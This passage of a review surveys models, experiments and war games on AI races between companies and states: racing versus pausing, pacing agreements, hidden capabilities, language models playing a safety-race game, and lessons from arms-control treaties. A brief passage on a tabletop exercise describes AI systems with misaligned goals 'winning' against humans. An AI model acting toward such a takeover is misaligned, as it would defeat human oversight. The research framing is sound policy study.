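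The model favours pausing in two ways. It assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, whereas a careful project could still fail. It also allows a paused country to win, because the pause is temporary and somebody eventually builds superintelligence. A country that stopped for good while its rival carried on would not have a 27% chance of winning. The 15% figure is also shaky, because Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys in which researchers judged how badly advanced AI might turn out, not how much danger racing adds.

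Governments also act on their perception of C, which may differ from its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence is weaker than their algebra. An institute costs little to set up, and founding one does not show how much strategic advantage a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

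### Cutting corners when the others are close

Rivals can take a course between racing and a full pause by keeping some precautions and skipping others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and most later work starts from its model. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity towards each other, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

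The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2. A team can then gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, while differences in capability can be worth up to two.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
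| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in this model because a team that will probably lose gives up little by taking risks with safety. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take those risks, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. Enmity increases the danger in every case, so trust between the teams, shared discoveries or a merger would reduce it.

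When every team knows the others' capabilities, the best team in the model keeps only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 points means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of a full point means no danger. By this reasoning, today's frontier is dangerous, because the leading American companies are close in capability and can all test each other's released models.

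That conclusion depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its edge. Real research involves luck, and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) drops this assumption. When luck counts for more, cutting corners adds less to a team's chance of winning, so teams do less of it. The paper finds that open information, where everyone knows everyone's capability, is then often safer than private information. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and ease off, which outweighs the harm done by rivals who discover that they are close. Open information is more dangerous only in races where a small edge nearly settles the result.

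Emery and colleagues also consider races in which the losers can cause disasters. If safety depends on the sum of all teams' precautions, each team relies on the others to be careful, much as countries rely on one another to cut carbon emissions, and the danger rises. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a company in third place also runs powerful models.

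### Watching a rival and responding

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond when a rival cuts corners. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei's September essay, to find out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

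Each firm's speed runs from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum. A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and going further above it never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

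In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race forever. In the other, the pacing profile, the firm that is behind races, while the leader stops or moves only as fast as the safety threshold until its rival has caught up. From then on, both move only as fast as the threshold. The follower races to close the gap, and the leader will accept losing its lead if it expects a safe and profitable future afterwards.

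The effective hazard determines which pattern can last. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as unattractive to the firms as the actual risk does. Its two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1.0 when α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5).

- Below 0.5, the firms race. Growing together is worth more to them than the danger costs, and no promise to pace forever is credible.
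- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both patterns are stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each still races if it expects the other to race no matter what.
- Above 1.0, perpetual racing breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never will.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. Its own growth still suffers, but so does its rival's, whereas a firm that slows down alone gives up growth and gets nothing in return.

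Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the two resume racing once the follower catches up, the leader's payoff is 0.3396. If it races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448. This small difference is enough to make the leader race. It would slow down if it expected the follower to hold back after catching up, so a credible agreement in this range could change the outcome without changing either side's interests.

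Faster safety research also helps, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. If safety advanced at 0.8 of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Patience helps too when the danger rises during a race. But the pacing profile does not help firms that start too late, when the frontier is already far above the threshold. A leader would then have to wait so long, in so much danger, that it would prefer to race forever.

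#### Hidden capabilities

In the models so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, companies use AI models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race unseen for the length of the delay and build a lead that its rival's late response cannot erase.

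If the hazard is too low for pacing, the delay before firms see each other's work makes no difference, and if the hazard is high enough, firms can sustain pacing despite any delay. In the middle range, pacing holds only if the delay is short, and a lower hazard requires a shorter delay. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the limit when the hazard is constant above the threshold and profits are discounted at a rate of 3, with the other numbers as before. The delay must be below 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and below 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay.

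This result concerns a different use of information from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, so the two don't contradict each other. In a one-off race, a team that learns a rival's capability knows how much it must skimp on safety to win, whereas in a continuing race, a firm that sees a rival's speed can respond before the rival gains from cheating. An evaluator who reported only whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace might let rivals detect cheating without revealing how capable the company is.

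Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits in a disaster. Owners who also value their lives would find it easier to slow down. But they also assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, which probably makes pacing look better than it is. If researchers learn about safety mainly from the newest models, as supporters of racing argue, slowing the frontier would slow the threshold too.

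### What pushes companies to go so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes to racing. Three companies in the model choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both numbers from an illustration by the AI Futures Project.

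Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from month to month. A total of 0.12, for example, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing company will accept one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total by 0.083, or 8.3%. Gan splits this hurdle into three parts:

- 0.25% is ordinary impatience, since money is worth more sooner.
- 0.50% arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry.
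- 7.5% comes from the contest for commercial leadership, since a month's delay gives rivals a better chance of winning it.

If one rule set the pace for all three companies, none would lose ground to the others, and together they would take all of the danger into account. Only the 0.25% would remain, and the companies would take 69 months instead of 18.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
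|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| One company slows alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three race, with a quarter of compute on safety | 75% | 54% |

The 0.06% is so small because compute doubles every six months in the model, so the companies end with almost 3,000 times as much as they started with. The model also omits what they earn from customers in the meantime, a large part of the cost or benefit of waiting. The limit of one year's delay is closer to what Amodei is asking for, but it would reduce the danger by less than half even if it bound every company.

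The 7.5% for the contest is the part of the hurdle that the other two motives don't explain. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. At that strength, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, which is not implausible. But assuming a different share of compute for research would change the 7.5% figure.

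How much the contest matters depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each company already counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would already be down to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%, and the failure to count the full danger becomes the larger problem. Because the motives multiply each other, it is misleading to ask which one is to blame.

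Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make each one race harder. The hurdle is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of what it discovered, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. Plan A's Total Research Transparency would come close to immediate publication. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, which the model leaves out.

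Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement of September 2026. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, each company still has the same reason to hurry, and the race does not slow. The accord's audits could reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company raised safety from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would not fall further because the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

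A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a great achievement for a voluntary accord, and Gan may undersell it. It is harder to tell whether the audits would produce anything like a fivefold increase in safety work. Gan's model does not address that, and the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. The model's finding about acting alone is more useful to a company deciding what to do now. A company that nearly stopped its capability research would achieve only 27% of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound every company.

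### Paying the follower in technology

Nobody can impose a common rule on both the United States and China. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) looks for a deal that two rival states would keep out of self-interest. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

In one model, two states, a leader and a follower, do research over many rounds. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, and at some unknown point a discovery will bring transformative AI, which greatly rewards the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state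 breaks the deal, both race from then on.

Paying the follower would not work as well as sharing technology with it. A leader that paid every year would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and the follower, knowing this, would refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the follower could take it and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race, and that threat makes the leader keep honouring the deal.

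Whether the deal is possible depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. When ordinary AI advances are not very valuable, a large gap is enough, because a follower that is far behind has little to gain from racing. When they are more valuable, the follower would race however far behind it was, and the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of bringing transformative AI. The deal then works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind, because a follower one behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. If ordinary advances are extremely valuable, the deal is not possible at any gap.

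Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will pay even a fairly distant rival to drop out of the race. This goes against the common view that AI matters too much for rivals to cooperate.

Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can survive when neither side can fully check on the other. If the leader hides some discoveries, the follower has little to fear because it has already conceded the final breakthrough. The leader can tolerate a little secret research by the follower, and a large secret programme would probably show up in hiring and purchases. Inspectors would still be needed, but they would only have to catch large violations, which is much easier than catching all of them.

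The model measures the gap in discoveries, not months, so it cannot be used to judge whether the American lead over China is in the right range. It also assumes that a state can give away useful technology without giving away the means to build something dangerous. That was easier with nuclear power than it would be with AI, where the same algorithm can improve both a medical model and a cyberweapon. Unlike Amodei's three steps, Plan A would risk giving away the means to build something dangerous along with the useful technology.

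The follower in this deal also accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first. If Salib is right that China will refuse to be permanently second, it would not sign the deal. The leader also continues its research at full speed, so the deal prevents the follower's accidents but leaves little extra time to make the leader's own systems safe.

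## Experiments and war games

Mathematical models usually assume that rivals calculate their interests correctly. Researchers have put people in simulated races to see how they actually behave. The evidence so far is thin, consisting mainly of one experiment with paid volunteers, a repeat of it with language models, and a few series of war games for officials and experts.

### A race for two pounds

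In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers compete online as companies seeking "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis included 338 people. Everyone who finished earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. The instructions described a race to develop a technology and did not mention AI.

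In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points, worth 2p each:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the end. When the race ended, the player with more steps won 100 points (£2), and players who tied got 50 points each.

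Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. At the end, the computer calculated this risk by multiplying the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner faced the risk, unless the players tied, in which case each faced their own. A loser faced none and kept the few points earned along the way.

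Suppose Ann and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60% and their race ends after five rounds. Ann chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe in the other four, while Ben always chooses Safe. Ann earns 2.4 points in the first round and 4 in the rest, for a total of 6.4. Ben earns 0.6 and then 4, for a total of 4.6. Ann has moved 5.5 steps to Ben's 5, so she wins the 100-point prize and has 106.4 points. Because she chose Unsafe in one round out of five, she has a 12% chance of losing them all. Her average payoff is therefore 93.6 points, or £1.87, while Ben receives 9p.

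The table compares this race with three others of the same length.

| Choices over five rounds | Ann's steps | Ben's steps | Ann's average points | Ben's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 5 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Ann Unsafe in round 1 only | 5.5 | 5 | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| Ann Unsafe in round 1, Ben Unsafe in round 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Both always Unsafe | 7.5 | 7.5 | 24 | 24 |

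A player can beat a careful rival by taking a risk in just one round, and the rival can draw level by doing the same. Both are then worse off than if neither had taken the risk, like two companies that each skip a month of testing and release on the same day.

With a maximum risk of 10%, there is hardly a dilemma. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61.2 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, the Unsafe pair averages only 27.2 points each, and with 90%, 6.8.

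### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The game theory in the paper implies that Unsafe play should nearly disappear at 90%, which is far from what happened. The result is evidence against the idea that convincing rivals of a greater danger will be enough to slow them down, though 60% may already have seemed so high that 90% felt no different.

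The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after adjusting for the players' age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups played at different times and were not very alike. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

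A second registered prediction was that players' taste for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Their picks did not predict how they raced. If the same is true of executives, replacing a bold one with a cautious one might change less than people expect.

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other factors associated with Unsafe play. The clearest was the opponent's previous move. They estimate that a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the opponent played Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the opponent played Unsafe. People who started the race with an Unsafe move also tended to make more Unsafe moves later.

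But the estimate depends on the method. The researchers had planned a different regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the 70% figure for a player whose own last move was Safe falls to about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

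The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50% to 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear link to risk-taking.

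The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be reckless that AI companies don't have. Since only winners could suffer a setback, a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe for the extra points without risk. An AI company in third place can still cause a disaster, and the damage would extend beyond its own earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they tested only private risk, and that the links between players' choices and their opponents' moves or race position do not prove cause and effect.

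Losing £2 is so unlike losing a war or a company that the 56% is not a reliable estimate of how often a government would cut corners. But these players had no ideology, no shareholders and no history with each other, and many still took risks that left both worse off on average, so a race can evidently start without national hostility. A board or a cabinet might be more careful because it has advisers and weeks to think, or less careful because investors or voters punish it for losing. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

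Fernández Domingos and Han recommend easing competitive pressure through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. Competition was equally strong in every group, and participants could not talk to their opponents or make binding promises. They could all see their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. This suggests that watching a rival, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may not produce restraint without some agreement about how to use the information.

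### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included both of the original researchers gave the game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the 340 people who had finished the experiment. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and which fact about the game best predicted a player's next choice.

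| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who was ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

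GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it did not respond to its opponent as people did. Claude Opus 5 was much more sensitive to risk than people were, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

People also varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simple program that guessed who had played each race was right 97% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 33% of the time for people, because nearly every model played like at least one person.

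Instructions greatly changed how the models played. In some races, the researchers added a description of the company's executive, on a six-point scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, measured before the race, had made almost no difference to their play. A minister who asked a model how to handle a rival might therefore get advice that depended mostly on which model it was and how the request was worded.

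Pham and colleagues also tested the two small OpenAI models in races with three to five companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that more competitors usually mean more danger, but neither OpenAI model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. It took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe in 33% of rounds when in last place and 20% when in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe more than 80% of the time whatever its position.

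It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a weaker model outside that group, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but most of the seven were small, cheap models, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier". The results are a good reason not to use language models in place of people in research on AI races, and they provide very little evidence about what governments would do.

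### War games with officials and experts

War games produce less clean data than experiments, but their players know the subject and the situation is closer to a real one. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race between states and companies. It began in 2018 as a loosely structured exercise and got firmer rules the following year. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, said that attempts to shorten it much further had failed. The creators also made an online version but find the board game more instructive.

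Unlike the players in the two-pound race, these teams can negotiate, and governments and companies can pursue different aims. This makes the game more useful for studying how an agreement might form or collapse. It is less useful for estimating how likely an agreement is, because the designers decide how fast the technology advances and what each team can do. The share of sessions that end in a treaty is therefore not the probability that the United States and China would sign one.

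RAND runs a larger series called Day After AGI, in which each exercise lasts about two hours. Girven, one of the RAND researchers who run it, counts 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. The players come from government, research and the technology industry. Two reports on the series, both titled *Infinite Potential*, cover scenarios that were not about a race. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario four times that began with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

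The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) ran six times. Players act as senior officials advising the US president on national security. They first learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

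The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures to act in time.

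In effect, they were arguing about the two sides of Abraham and colleagues' formula, which are how much more first place is worth than second and how much danger haste adds. Although they were experienced and had been given the same briefing, they did not agree on either. Many of them wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claim to have reached AGI was true and whether the lead would last. Better information could lead a real government away from racing, by showing that a rival's breakthrough gives only a brief advantage, or toward it, by confirming the fears of those who want to race.

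The players often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and they also considered giving AI companies access to secret government data. Washington could do all of these things alone. A deal with China would need Beijing's agreement, and the game could not test whether Beijing would agree, because everyone played on the American side and the scenario had fixed China's programme in advance.

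Role-play also has few consequences for the players. An official who recommends talks with Beijing in a two-hour exercise does not have to defend them in Congress, and one who recommends racing does not have to live with the results. Their arguments are probably more informative than their choices, because a real committee would hear the same arguments about first-mover advantage and safety, possibly from some of the same people.

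The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has a tabletop exercise in which one player acts for the AI systems, whose goals may or may not match what people want. In one session, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, while the other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AI systems won easily, partly because China had much less leverage than the United States. One session of each is weak evidence, and the designers' assumptions about leverage may have determined the result. If those assumptions are right, though, a cautious follower can do little to slow a leader that is determined to race.

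## Arms agreements between rival states

Governments that distrust each other have signed arms agreements for more than a century, with mixed results. Their record shows how governments behave when the stakes are high. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why there are so few such agreements. Arms races waste money (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and two rivals that both limited their weapons could keep the same balance of power for less.

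Rival states rarely agree to limit their arms. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also discover where the air defences are weak or how little ammunition the army has. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection would reveal cheating without exposing either country to attack.

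### How much a rival needs to see

Coe and Vaynman put this argument into a formula, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose an agreement leaves a country 20 points better off than an arms race would. In any year, the country could secretly try to build a banned weapon. An attempt uses up 1 point and has a 10% chance of success. Success would leave the country 60 points better off than an arms race, or 40 better than the agreement. If the rival never notices failed attempts, each attempt gains the country 3 points on average (10% of 40, minus 1). If the rival does notice a failed attempt, the agreement ends and the country loses its 20 points. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of noticing a failed attempt. If success were worth 120 points instead of 60, the rival would need a one-in-two chance of noticing to deter cheating.

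A state can sometimes check a rival's compliance with an arms agreement from outside, using spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on these alone a closed deal. An open deal also needs the rival's cooperation, usually by admitting inspectors. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an open deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A large gain from cheating makes better inspection necessary, but does not by itself rule out an agreement.

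Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of inspections that exposed too much is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It had reason to, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors also wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam personally. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is hard to know, since American officials also wanted to remove Saddam, but a country that has suspended its weapons programmes can evidently still have good reasons to obstruct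 inspectors.

The table compares seven treaties and one plan that the rivals never adopted.

| Agreement | Main terms | Means of checking | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Fixed shares of battleship tonnage | Spies and the press | 1923–1936 | Fewer battleships, more cruisers |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | An international authority owns all dangerous nuclear work | International ownership and inspection | Never | Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 |
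| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states keep nuclear weapons and the others renounce them | International inspectors | Since 1970 | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Total ban | No formal system | Since 1975 | Large secret Soviet programme |
| SALT I (1972) | Limits on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | 1972–1977 | Steady launcher numbers, many more warheads |
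| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | 1988–2019 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the US later left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Total ban | International inspectors | Since 1997 | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
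| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites and inspectors | 2011–2026 | No successor |

### Battleships and atomic bombs

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan accepted its smaller share after the Americans and British agreed not to add fortifications to Pacific possessions such as the Philippines. Those fortifications would have made it easier for them to fight near Japan.

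The treaty had no inspectors because it did not need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists would notice an extra one long before it was ready. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but those limits would have required inspectors because airliners could become bombers and any man of military age was a potential soldier. Britain refused to accept inspections because it feared they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

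The Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of cruisers, the next largest warships after battleships, but not their number, so the navies competed by building cruisers right up to the size limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this competition, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers further. By then, Japanese officers who resented their country's share were gaining influence. Japan abandoned the system, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. They had held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, a fair achievement even though the treaty could not prevent a world war. An AI agreement that capped only the compute used in training could shift competition in a similar way, since companies can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

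The Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was far more ambitious. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would have owned and controlled all the dangerous steps in producing nuclear fuel, from mining uranium to enriching it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The report on which Baruch based the plan relied more on this ownership than on inspections, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal whatever its purpose.

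Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was working. The Soviet counter-proposal, the Gromyko Plan of the same month, would have banned and destroyed the bombs first. Each country wanted the other to take the first risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), also cites excessive secrecy, domestic politics and the beginning of the Cold War as causes of the failure.

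The plan did badly on Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. Foreign managers in Soviet mines and factories would have learned exactly where the sites were, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs to drop on them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about four years after the Americans, so Bush and Conant's prediction was nearly right. American proposals to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to slow AI development could fail for a similar reason.

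### From satellites to inspectors

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers and first moved them to pursue nuclear arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty that the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hard ones to check.

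In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets refused and the Americans privately disliked too. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have left it behind. In 1972, SALT I limited long-range missile forces without inspectors. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance, and the agreement limited launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them.

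Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to the separation of nuclear missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so a satellite photograph of a launch pad could not show which it was for. By the end of the decade, missiles sat in underground silos, and space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different preparations for an AI agreement. Governments should work on better sensors if the satellites mattered most, but they might have to keep military and commercial computing in different buildings, which would be expensive, if the separation did.

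SALT I had a gap like the one for cruisers. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides fitted several warheads to many of their missiles.

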